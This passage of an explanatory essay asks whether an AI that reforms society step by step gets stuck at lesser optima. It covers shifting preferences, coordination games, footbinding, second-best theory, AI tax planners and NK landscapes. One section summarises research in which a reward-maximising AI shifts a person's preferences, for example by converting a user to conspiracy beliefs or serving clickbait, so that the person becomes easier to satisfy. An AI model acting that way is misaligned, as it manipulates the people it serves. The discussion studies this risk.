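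Kloumann and Tygert also claim that inherited constraints, such as existing technology, capital and social structures, usually shape the outcome more than any optimising within them does. If so, the starting point matters more than the climbing rule. But their support is again a handful of examples, such as the part brand-building played in Coca-Cola's prominence.

### When reforms change the people behind the score

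A moral objective may depend on what people want, and reforms can change what people want. The landscape can therefore change as the AI climbs it, though so far we have treated it as fixed. The order of reforms can then decide where the climb ends, even if there is only one peak at any given time.

Suppose a town can have long working hours with high pay or short hours with lower pay, and the AI can switch between them in one step. Each arrangement's score is how highly the residents think of it, and they grow used to whichever one they live under.

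| Residents' preferences | Long hours | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 51 | 50 |
| After a period of long hours | 60 | 40 |
| After a period of short hours | 45 | 80 |

The two arrangements are neighbours, so at any moment the better one is the only peak. In the first period, long hours score 51 and short hours score 50, so an AI that picks the higher score in each period chooses long hours. The residents get used to the money and come to prefer long hours by 60 to 40, so the AI keeps long hours. If it had chosen short hours first, the residents would have come to prefer those by 80 to 45, and the AI would have kept short hours instead.

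Looking further ahead would not by itself have told the AI whether short or long hours were better. Even with the same facts about the town, the answer depends on which people's preferences the AI counts, and on when those people hold them. If it adds up the scores residents give in each period, two periods of short hours total 130 (50 + 80) and two of long hours total 111 (51 + 60). If it scores both periods by residents' preferences today, short hours total 100 and long hours total 102.

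Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave an early formal account of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an AI's action can change both the world and a person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions), and each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The town is normatively ambiguous because today's residents would choose long hours, while residents used to short hours would not.

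In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if its horizon is longer than two periods. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started out as a believer, an AI following the same rule would keep him one and draw him back if he began to lose interest.

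Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a person can have either of two reward functions, and the AI can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, an AI that maximises the total score over a long enough horizon will always cause it. The total rises because the person becomes easier to satisfy, so the AI's objective doesn't need to reward the change itself.

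Looking only one step ahead, as a hill-climber does, does not reliably protect people from this. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait raises a user's engagement at once but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including ones that use the person's initial, current or final preferences. Each could either encourage influence that people may not want or be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. The examples are deliberately tiny and concern one person at a time. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the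 model could be adapted to a whole society's changing values, but leave that for later work.

Including people's preferences in the state formally restores a fixed landscape, much as including history helped with transitions. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this does not settle which preferences should be used to score the states. They also note that the same numbers can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on what they represent. If the second column of the town's table described a gambling app instead of short hours, few people would want the AI to introduce it for the sake of the 80.

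### Later work on shifting preferences

Even collecting the scores can change them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which covers training AI systems on people's judgements of their output, notes that preferences can shift while someone labels many examples in a row. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies deliberately influencing people's preferences to fit the model of human choice that the designers have assumed.

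Kanwal and Tran, who also worked on *Bounded Morality*, argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that no AI system can avoid this kind of influence, because people form their preferences partly through the tools and institutions they use. They want designers to govern how preferences change over time, so that the changes stay coherent, survive people's reflection and do not come from manipulation. They think some deliberate shaping is acceptable, as when schools teach civic values or health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing.

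Kanwal and Tran also draw on psychological research which found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If societies behave the same way, path dependence will be strongest where the first choice is nearly a tie, as it is in the town. An AI comparing scores would treat those choices as the least important.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a different danger, an AI that holds people to their past values. In the simplest version, a user's values move towards the assistant's picture of them at rate α, and towards the values that suit present conditions at rate w. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, the user's values end up trailing behind by

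lag = v × (α + λ) / (λw).

With the model's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times v, compared with 20 times v without the assistant's pull. In a simulated population, a sudden, very large change in conditions left users with a strong pull (α = 0.5) badly adapted for a long time. They kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly.

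Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in, but their equations for a single user describe a delay. If conditions stop changing while the assistant keeps updating and the user keeps learning, the user's values eventually match those conditions from any starting point. In the town, however, the first choice changes where the climb ends. In the model, fitting in with present conditions also counts as success. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such conditions may sometimes be morally necessary, so a population that adapts quickly is not always improving.

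These models are simple, but AI systems can change people's minds in practice. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. Most people would approve of this change, which is Bob's story in reverse, but the same ability could serve either purpose.

### When the order does no harm

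Path dependence can be harmless if every route leads to a peak of the same value. For example, it hardly matters whether a country adopted driving on the left or on the right. But peaks with equal scores can benefit different people. If two peaks each score 80 but one favours tenants and the other landlords, both groups have good reason to care about the order of reforms.

It also does little harm if society can cheaply undo a wrong first step. From 100, a legislature could abolish the first institution, return to 000 and begin with the second. But a strict hill-climber will not do this, because the first move lowers the score by 10. A law that a legislature could repeal in an afternoon is therefore permanent as far as such an AI is concerned, unless somebody else can overrule it. (Some changes are hard for anyone to reverse, which is a separate problem.)

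Repeal is less of a safeguard when people's preferences have shifted. The town could return to short hours at any time, but after a period of long hours the residents no longer want to. Asking them whether the reform succeeded would not reveal the problem, because they would say yes, and so would the residents of a town that had chosen short hours.

An AI that can estimate the scores of societies that do not yet exist could check for path dependence before it changes anything, by simulating the climb several times with different rules and different first steps. If every simulated climb ended at the same state, the order would probably not matter much. If some ended at 100 and others at 111, people could compare the two before leaving 000. In the town, the simulation would also have to predict how each arrangement would change the residents, and today's residents would have to decide how much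 weight to give preferences they do not yet have.

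## How can an inferior social arrangement be stable?

In the earlier examples, one climber moved a whole society from state to state. But real arrangements often last because each person does best by going along with them as long as everyone else does. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no one gains by changing only their own behaviour. An arrangement can be an equilibrium without being a local optimum, or the reverse, because an equilibrium depends on what the people involved want, while a local optimum depends on the moral objective and the steps open to the AI.

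### Two games with two players

In a *stag hunt*, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. The table gives both players' payoffs, and their total is the moral score. When only one player hunts stag or cooperates, that player gets 0.

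| Players who hunt stag, or cooperate | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: payoffs | 3 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Stag hunt: total | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: payoffs | 1 and 1 | 0 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: total | 2 | 5 | 6 |

When both hunt hare, neither hunter will switch to stag alone, because their payoff would fall from 3 to 0. The total payoff would also fall, from 6 to 3. Both hunting hare is therefore an equilibrium and a local optimum, even though both hunting stag would give a higher total.

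In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a person who cooperates alone goes from 1 to 0. But the total payoff rises from 2 to 5 when one person switches to cooperating, and to 6 when both do. So mutual defection is not a local optimum for an AI that can set people's behaviour directly and maximises the total. Mutual cooperation is the global optimum, but it is not an equilibrium, because each person could raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The AI would have to keep preventing this.

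Whether mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a local optimum depends on the moral objective. When one person starts to cooperate, that person loses one point and the other gains four, so the total rises. If the AI instead scored a society by its worst-off member, the score would fall from 1 to 0 when one person cooperated and rise to 3 only when both did. Mutual defection would then be a local optimum, though not the global one.

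The AI can get stuck in different arrangements depending on which changes it can bring about. We assume that it still refuses any step that lowers the total, and that people follow advice only when doing so benefits them.

| What the AI can do | Starting from two hare hunters | Starting from two defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Advise one person at a time | stuck at 6 | stuck at 2 |
| Propose a joint change that either person may refuse | reaches 8 | stuck at 2 |
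| Set one person's behaviour at a time | stuck at 6 | reaches 6 |
| Set both people's behaviour at once | reaches 8 | reaches 6 |

A joint proposal works in the stag hunt because a hunter who expects the other to go after the stag has no reason to back out. In the dilemma, both players have a reason to back out, however clearly they agreed. Surprisingly, the AI in the third row, which can give individuals orders but cannot coordinate them, solves the dilemma but fails at the stag hunt, where an announcement would have been enough.

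The distinction between the two games is less sharp when people meet repeatedly. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of AI methods for designing social and economic rules, points out that a fishery that people share indefinitely may have several equilibria, including some in which everyone limits their catch and others in which everyone overfishes until the stock collapses. A planner might then be able to design rules that make the better equilibria more likely.

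Governments mostly change payoffs instead of setting behaviour. If the AI can only write laws, a state is a law and the equilibrium people settle into under it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a law could fine people for defecting and put the money into a public fund, so that the fine itself does not change the total. A fine of 0.5 changes nobody's behaviour, and the score stays at 2. With a fine of 1.5, one person cooperates and the other defects, for a score of 5. With a fine of 2.5, both cooperate, for a score of 6. An AI that adjusts the fine by 0.5 at a time never begins, because its first step does not raise the score.

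### How footbinding lasted and how it ended

The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) uses the stag-hunt pattern to explain Chinese footbinding in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. For about a thousand years, families bent their young daughters' toes under the sole and bandaged the feet to keep them about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died of it. Mackie argues that the custom began as a way for very rich men to keep control of their wives and concubines, then spread downward as families competed to marry their daughters into higher ranks. By 1835 it affected 50 to 80 per cent of women, depending on the place.

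Once footbinding had spread to ordinary Chinese families, they gained nothing from it. A man with one wife would have been better off if she could walk and work. But parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, and this was true as long as other parents believed it too. So even people who thought the custom useless bound their daughters' feet. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish it in 1665 with intimidating penalties and failed, and another edict failed in 1847.

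In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it gave unbound girls somebody to marry. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

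Mackie's diagram of the mechanism has no numbers, so the ones below are invented to fit its shape. They show what each choice is worth to a family that shares a marriage market with 100 others.

| Other families that do not bind | Value of binding | Value of not binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | 65 | 85 |

Binding is worth more when fewer families do it, because it gives a daughter an advantage over her rivals. Each family gets 40 if everyone binds and 85 if everyone stops, but a family that stops alone gets 10. Past the tipping point of 60, every remaining family does better by stopping.

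A group of about 40 can give up binding together without being worse off than before. Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears at this size, but in his diagram a member could still get 50 by going back to binding, compared with 40 for keeping the promise. Until the group reaches 60, something else has to hold it together. One candidate, which Mackie mentions, is the damage to a family's honour from breaking a public pledge.

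The societies also campaigned on the harm of binding and the advantages of natural feet. If the campaign lowers the value of binding by 6 points and raises the value of not binding by 6, the tipping point drops from 60 to 36. The 40 families that have already pledged now exceed it, so the rest follow. This would explain why years of persuasion could change many people's opinions while hardly any families stopped binding, and why the practice then collapsed.

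The same figures show how the two kinds of stability differ. With 101 families all binding, their values add up to 4,040. If one family stops, the total falls to 4,035, and it doesn't exceed 4,040 until 12 families have stopped. An AI that changed one family at a time, and accepted only changes that raised the total, would leave all 101 families binding.

But these values are those of the parents, who choose whether to bind. A moral objective that left out the girls' suffering would be hard to defend. If the objective also subtracts more than 5 points for each bound girl's suffering, beyond what her parents already count, the first family to stop binding makes things better, and so does every later one. Universal binding is then no longer a local optimum, although no family's incentives have changed.

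In that case, an AI that could set behaviour would end footbinding one family at a time. The Manchu emperors formally had that power, but an order that runs against an equilibrium is hard to enforce, and being able to command, as the earlier table uses the term, means being obeyed.

### Was it really a convention?

The campaign against footbinding may have contributed less to its end than Mackie thought. He reports in a footnote that the anthropologist Hill Gates had surveyed women who almost never remembered hearing propaganda against binding. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that binding kept small girls sitting still so that they could spin and weave for sale. According to Jiao's review of the book, they credit industrialisation, rather than education or a political campaign, with ending the practice in the villages.

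If they are right, village footbinding was much less like a stag hunt, because each family had its own economic reason to bind, whatever the neighbours did, and stopped when that reason went away. Families would not have had to become worse off before becoming better off, since binding had already lost its economic benefit. A planner would then need to change what girls' work earns, and a pledge to stop binding would achieve little.

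The speed of the decline doesn't show which explanation is right, since cheap factory cloth could also end a practice within a generation. Mackie's best evidence against a general modernisation story is that other family customs changed later and more slowly. For example, parents still arranged 54 per cent of the urban marriages in one survey for the years 1900 to 1938. He regards Gates's findings as compatible with his own, because families weighed a daughter's labour against her marriage prospects. *How moral progress happens*, a case study of the decline, concludes that economic change had made the decline close to inevitable and that the campaign probably brought it forward by years or possibly decades. That seems fair, and it leaves the convention account as part of the explanation, probably a larger part in the cities than in the villages.

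Mackie also predicted that pledges would help end female genital cutting in Africa, which gives the theory a second test. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali students in which 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted the practice abolished, yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned it for their own daughters. We would expect this pattern in an equilibrium that most people dislike. In a later chapter, Mackie reports that villages in Senegal came up with the pledge themselves, without knowing of his article.

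Later evidence is less favourable to the convention account. Using data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso, Novak argues in *Persistent norms and tipping points* that households differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will. There may then be no tipping point, and a community can settle at an intermediate rate of cutting. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (2025) also gives reasons to doubt that the convention account fits the community studied, and notes that programmes of public declarations have had mixed success. An AI that assumed a tipping point and organised a mass pledge could persuade only the families who were already nearly ready to stop.

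### When fixing one fault makes things worse

A society can also be stuck without any failure of coordination, because one fault in its institutions partly cancels another. Economists call this the problem of the *second best*. James Meade had worked through particular cases before Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster treated the problem generally in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, the best available policy may be to depart from the others too. According to an essay from the F. A. Hayek Program, this means that when there are two or more faults, a reformer who removes one is not guaranteed to improve things, and adding another might help.

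A polluting monopoly is an example. Buyers will take Q units of its product at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 50 worth of damage to people nearby. The welfare score is the total value to buyers minus both costs, or 30Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 30 units. The monopolist makes 40 units, holding back supply to keep the price up, while competing firms would make 80. The two reforms available to the AI are breaking up the monopoly and taxing each unit 50, the amount of damage it does.

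| | No tax | Tax of 50 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 400 (40 units) | 337.5 (15 units) |
| Competition | −800 (80 units) | 450 (30 units) |

Breaking up the monopoly without taxing it doubles the pollution, and taxing the monopoly without breaking it up cuts output much too far, even though a textbook would recommend each reform for the fault it addresses. An untaxed monopoly is therefore a local optimum that only the two reforms together improve on. Everyone in all four societies is already doing what pays best under the law, so better coordination among self-interested firms or customers wouldn't help.

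The theorem also suggests another way to improve matters. If the monopoly has to stay, the right tax is 20, which brings output down to 30 units and welfare up to 450. A tax equal to the damage is right only in a competitive market. An AI that could vary the rate would find this, so here the trap comes from offering it a single rate copied from an ideal economy. (Welfare reaches the full 450 only because this score ignores who gets the money. A second-best policy usually leaves some loss.)

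Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows that piecemeal reform isn't guaranteed to help, not that it usually fails. If two faults don't interact, fixing either one helps. How often institutions interact in this way is a question about the shape of the whole landscape. *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey of sixty years of work on the subject, reports that early studies asked when piecemeal policy is still right, while later ones dealt more with governments that lack information or policy tools. The Hayek Program essay is harsher and compares the theory to filling imaginary boxes. This criticism has some merit. The right tax in the example is easy to work out because the demand, the cost and the damage are all given, but a real planner would have to estimate all three.

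*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from markets to the choice of moral principles. If that extension is sound, a society that satisfies four out of five ideals need not be better than one that satisfies three, and an AI whose moral objective only counted satisfied ideals could make society worse.

### Learning agents in a stag hunt

Computer agents that learn by trial and error also settle into the hare equilibrium. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied such agents in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. The agents were trained by *policy gradient*, a method in which each agent repeatedly makes small adjustments to its probability of choosing each action so as to raise its own expected reward. Each agent is in effect hill-climbing on its own payoff, and none is hill-climbing on the total payoff.

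In the stag hunt above, a hunter whose partner goes after the stag with probability p expects 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so hunting stag is better only if p is above 3/4. If each agent starts with a random probability of hunting stag, between 0 and 1, both begin below 3/4 with probability 9/16, and both then move towards hunting hare. They can therefore end up hunting stag at most 44 per cent of the time.

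Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this bound. With payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag, 1 each when both hunt hare, 3 for a hunter who deserts a partner and −5 for the deserted partner, the bound is about 27 per cent. If the deserted partner loses 100 instead, it is about 2 per cent. They also trained agents with a standard algorithm, ten times for each of four sizes of loss. The agents rarely learned to hunt stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

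To remedy this, they trained the agents in many games with randomly altered payoffs, tested each resulting pair in the original game, and trained the best pair further there. Hunting stag is easy to learn in some of the altered games. If payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N attempts finds the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, or over 99 per cent for ten attempts.

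They then tried the method on larger games, including a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can catch more by hunting together, but the larger can eat the smaller at any moment. When losing mass carried no penalty, the method reached an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 for training the same kind of agents many times in parallel without altering the payoffs, and 3.2 for a method that rewards exploration. Each figure comes from only three repetitions.

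This study was designed to search for better equilibria. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is known and the method provably finds it. In Agar.io, nobody knows the best possible reward, so 8.9 is known only to be higher than the rewards the other methods found. The result is also an early one, from small networks that began with no knowledge of the game. Language models have probably been trained on text about stag hunts and may behave quite differently.

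### AI systems that set taxes

Other researchers have given an AI the role of lawmaker. In the AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce, simulated workers learn to maximise their after-tax income minus the effort of earning it, while a planner learns which tax rates lead to the highest social welfare once the workers have responded. The researchers compare the results with those of a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

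The first version of *The AI Economist* (2020) reported that the AI's tax policy achieved a 16 per cent better trade-off between equality and productivity than the baselines, which included the Saez formula. When human participants replaced the simulated workers, the AI's policy only matched the Saez formula on that trade-off, but it did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

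Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, first tested the method in an economy where everyone makes a single decision and the Saez formula is known to be optimal. The planner arrived at the same taxes as the formula. They then used a richer simulation, where 4 or 10 workers gather materials, trade and build houses over ten tax years. In one layout with four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8 per cent on total welfare, again weighted towards people with low incomes, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. It did so even though the workers learned to shift income between years to lower their tax.

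Only the first of these tests compared the planner with a known optimum. In the richer economy, Zheng and colleagues describe the taxes as approximately optimal for the fixed set of income brackets, but they report only that the taxes beat the baselines, so the planner may have stopped at an inferior local optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare function and on workers having no responses outside the model. The simulated workers could not hide income, for example.

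In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced both levels with language models. A hundred copies of a small Llama model played workers with backgrounds based on American census data, and another copy played the planner. The planner could change each tax rate by at most 20 points per tax year, so it more closely resembles a reformer taking limited steps. Karten and colleagues describe its task as climbing a rugged landscape of social welfare, but they did not measure how rugged the landscape is.

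With seven tax brackets, the planner's final rates scored 93 per cent above the current American ones. Karten and colleagues then tried variations around those rates and found a set that scored 114 per cent above, about a tenth better than the planner's. In a simpler version with three brackets, rates calculated from the Saez formula, starting from the planner's solution, also beat the planner's. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of an improvement over Saez solutions. They also suggest that the planner, though it easily beat the existing system, had not reached even a local optimum.

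Timing was part of the difficulty, because workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new tax rates. A planner that judged a reform sooner was measuring welfare before society had settled into its new equilibrium. When a tax year lasted 8 steps, the planner reached 62 per cent of the best known welfare, compared with 90 per cent when it lasted 128, though the runs with 8-step years also had fewer steps in total.

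Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. In a society of a hundred, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply under good planners and drifted under poor ones.

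## Is the landscape smooth enough for gradual improvement to work?

A hill-climbing AI could never get stuck at a local optimum if each institution had the same effect regardless of a society's other institutions. But institutions do affect one another, so how far gradual reform can take a society depends on the strength and form of these interactions. Nobody has measured these interactions for whole societies, and most of the argument rests on a mathematical model that biologists built for genes.

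### A model with adjustable ruggedness

The NK landscapes on which researchers compared climbing rules come from a model that Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and his collaborators introduced in the late 1980s. The NK model builds a landscape like this:

1. Take N features, each of which is either present or absent.
2. For each feature, choose K other features that affect it.
3. For every combination of a feature and its K partners, draw a random number. This is what the feature contributes in that combination, so each feature needs 2ᴷ⁺¹ numbers.
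4. Score a state by adding up the N contributions.

With three institutions and K = 1, each institution has one partner and four possible contributions. The numbers below are invented and differ from those of the eight-state society.

| Institution | Its partner | Both absent | Only partner exists | Only institution exists | Both exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | second | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
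| Second | third | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | first | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

In state 100, the first institution contributes 7, the second 5 and the third 6, for a total of 18. (An absent institution can contribute too, since its absence may be good or bad.) Introducing the second institution lowers its own contribution from 5 to 4 and the first institution's from 7 to 2, so the total drops to 12. Introducing the third instead gives a total of 11, and abolishing the first gives 10. State 100 is therefore a peak, and so is 011, with a total of 21.

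If K = 0, no feature's effect depends on any other feature, so each has one setting that is always better. The landscape therefore has a single peak, and any climb reaches it in at most N steps.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every feature affects every other. Changing one feature then redraws all N contributions, so a state's score is independent of its neighbours' scores. A state is a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest score, so a given state is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). As there are 2ᴺ states, the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). This is about 93 for N = 10, and about 35 million for a society with thirty yes/no institutions.

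Intermediate values of K usually give fewer peaks than completely random scores would. Ochoa and colleagues studied landscapes with 16 choices and K = 4, which had 178 peaks on average. With completely random scores, the expected number would be 3,855.

### Markets, bureaucracies and votes

Scott Page, who studies complex systems, has a model of society that works much the same way, and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus builds on it in a reply to his critics. In Page's model, a society has ten domains and runs each by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. To choose a firm to build roads, for example, it could hold an auction, let officials apply fixed criteria, or have elected representatives vote.

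That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements. Each has 20 neighbours, because each of the ten domains can switch to two alternatives. If the scores were independent, one arrangement in 21 would be a peak, or about 2,812 in all. But two societies that differ only in how they hire road builders are presumably about equally just, so their scores would not be independent, and this figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast.

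Still, the best way to run one domain can depend on how a society runs the others. Page gives the example of a university that has to assign professors to courses and students to classes. If students bid for places, administrators can use the prices to see which professors students want for which courses, and assign professors well. Without the prices, administrators would probably assign them badly, and a vote among the professors might work better. So whether bureaucracy or democracy is better for assigning professors depends on whether there is a market for assigning students.

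Habits can have a similar effect. People who deal mostly with markets may learn to look after their own interests, which suits another market but can damage a bureaucracy. In the extreme case, all-market, all-bureaucracy and all-democracy societies could each be local optima. The best design for one institution can also depend on the design of others, as in a federation, where different levels of government guard against one another's overreach.

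Page doesn't think reformers should try to get rid of these interactions. In Kauffman's model, the highest peak is tallest when K, the amount of interaction, is intermediate, so a society whose institutions didn't interact would be easy to improve but would have less to gain.

### Gaus and The Choice

Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) uses ruggedness to settle a dispute about whether reformers need to know what a perfectly just society would look like. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, traces the dispute to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that reformers don't need this knowledge, just as we can tell which of two places is higher without knowing anything about the highest mountain. Sen was in effect recommending hill-climbing. The philosopher John Simmons objected to its main weakness, which is that reformers who only look for higher ground may get stuck on a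 lesser peak.

As Wiens explains it, Gaus thinks Sen and Simmons are each right about a different kind of landscape. Sen is right if there is only one peak. If the landscape is so rugged that neighbouring societies have unrelated scores, knowing the ideal helps only someone who can judge every society with great precision. Simmons is right only about moderately rugged landscapes, where we can tell which nearby steps lead up, but going up may take us away from the highest peak.

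Gaus believes that most pictures of an ideal society put us on ground of this third kind. He gives an example with four domains, scored by a democratic socialist:

| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present society | bureaucracy | market | market | market | 50 |
| First reform | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| Second reform | bureaucracy | market | bureaucracy | market | 60 |
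| Ideal | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

Letting people vote on public goods makes the society more like the ideal but less just, because great wealth corrupts the vote. If officials set incomes, the society becomes more just, but experts gain power, which the socialist regards as a move away from self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma The Choice, because a society can either take the improvement available now or give it up to get closer to the ideal. He argues that the dilemma becomes practically certain as a society has more institutions and more connections between them.

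The Choice is harder because we can't trust the figure of 100. It is hard to predict how a society would work if markets supplied its public goods, officials distributed its private goods, voters set incomes and a market allocated jobs. Gaus thinks we have useful knowledge only of societies close to our own, so a reformer who heads for the ideal gives up a fairly safe gain for a very uncertain one. He also expects that we would drastically revise our view of the ideal as we approached it. An AI might make better predictions than people, but it would have to learn from the same history, which contains few examples of such societies.

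However, The Choice is a less serious problem than being stuck. If we count the domains in the table, the second reform is no further from the ideal than the present society, since both differ from it in three. It is further away only on the socialist's view of which institutions resemble each other, and Gaus accepts that someone with a different view might not face The Choice here. Moving away from the ideal also doesn't trap a society. After the second reform, this one might introduce votes on public goods, then on incomes and then on jobs, with scores of, for example, 70, 85 and 100. A hill-climber that took the immediate improvement would then still reach the ideal.

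In Page's ten-domain model, too, an arrangement more similar to the ideal can be less just. Suppose the ideal is MMMBBBDDDD, where each letter assigns a domain to market, bureaucracy or democracy, and it scores 100. MMMBBBDDMB differs from it in only two domains and scores 80, while MMDMMMBBBB differs in eight and scores 90. A hill-climber would choose the second, but whether it then gets stuck below the ideal depends on the scores of the arrangements in between.

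### Is the landscape only a metaphor?

Wiens worries that talk of mountains and maps directs attention to how societies move toward justice and away from how we know which societies are more just. In Gaus's model, every society has a justice score, but the model doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Wiens compares this to the Human Development Index, in which a country's score depends only on its own life expectancy, education and income. He thinks philosophers defend their ideals by comparing societies with one another, within limits set by their assumptions about how people behave. He also points out that exact scores are harder to justify than a ranking.

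Gaus replies that the mountain range began as a metaphor but is now a formal model. Game theory similarly drew on board games about war, but "player" and "strategy" now have exact definitions, and people can use them without thinking about board games. Once we have a score for each society and a measure of how similar societies are, "peak" and "ruggedness" have exact meanings too. Gaus deliberately left the black box closed so that his argument would apply to any theory of justice.

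This is a good answer to the objection that the landscape is only a metaphor. Peaks do not depend on exact scores either, only on how each state ranks against its neighbours. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues point out in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) that comparisons between neighbours cannot show which peak is the highest. An AI with only these comparisons would therefore not know whether a better peak existed.

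But we can't learn how rugged real societies are from an exact definition of ruggedness. The numbers in the NK model are random, and a result that is nearly certain for random numbers may be false for institutions that people designed to work together.

### Does interaction always create peaks?

Gaus supports his picture with the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of real institutions depend strongly on one another, so changing one may lead to a very different outcome. This is good evidence that K is greater than zero. But strong interactions between institutions can create a second peak only if they can turn a good reform into a bad one.

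Suppose an independent court adds 10 points to a society's score, but a weak press reduces this by 3 and a divided parliament by 4. Even with both, the court adds 3 points, so introducing it is always an improvement. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes the general case for features that interact in pairs. If each feature's own effect is too large for its partners to reverse, even together, the landscape has one peak and every climb is short.

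Lesser peaks require a reversal in which each of two reforms changes whether the other is an improvement. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of the biological research, cites a proof that a landscape with n peaks has at least n − 1 of these reversals if no two neighbours have equal scores. The eight-state society has one such reversal at state 100, where adding either missing institution alone lowers the score but adding both raises it.

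An AI could look for such pairs before it started. Thirty institutions make 435 pairs, so checking them all from the present state would be feasible. But this would miss reversals that appear only after other reforms, and finding reversals would not prove that the landscape has many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report that a landscape with very many features can have a single peak even when nearly every pair shows a reversal.

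### Sparse interactions

Hwang and colleagues cite experiments in which real genetic landscapes were less rugged than landscapes with completely random scores. Social landscapes are probably smoother than random ones too, because most institutions have little effect on most others. Fishing quotas and school curricula, for example, hardly affect each other. But being smoother than random does not mean that gradual reform will usually succeed.

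Landscapes with few interactions can still be difficult to cross. Srivastava and colleagues explain that if K stays the same while the number of features grows, the chance that an upward route connects two distant states falls towards zero. Completely random landscapes have many more peaks, but their high peaks can often be reached from far away.

The reason is that a blocked pair stays blocked if nothing else affects it. Suppose a country needs to replace both its land registry and its system of property courts, and replacing either one alone would make things worse. If the two interact only with each other, no reform elsewhere can make either step worth taking on its own. In a denser network, a third reform might do so. Suppose a society has 20 such separate pairs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being blocked. The chance that none is blocked is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

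One major advantage of sparse interactions is that the traps are small. An AI that could change two institutions at once would fix every blocked pair in this example. If the institutions all affected one another, two-institution reforms would help less.

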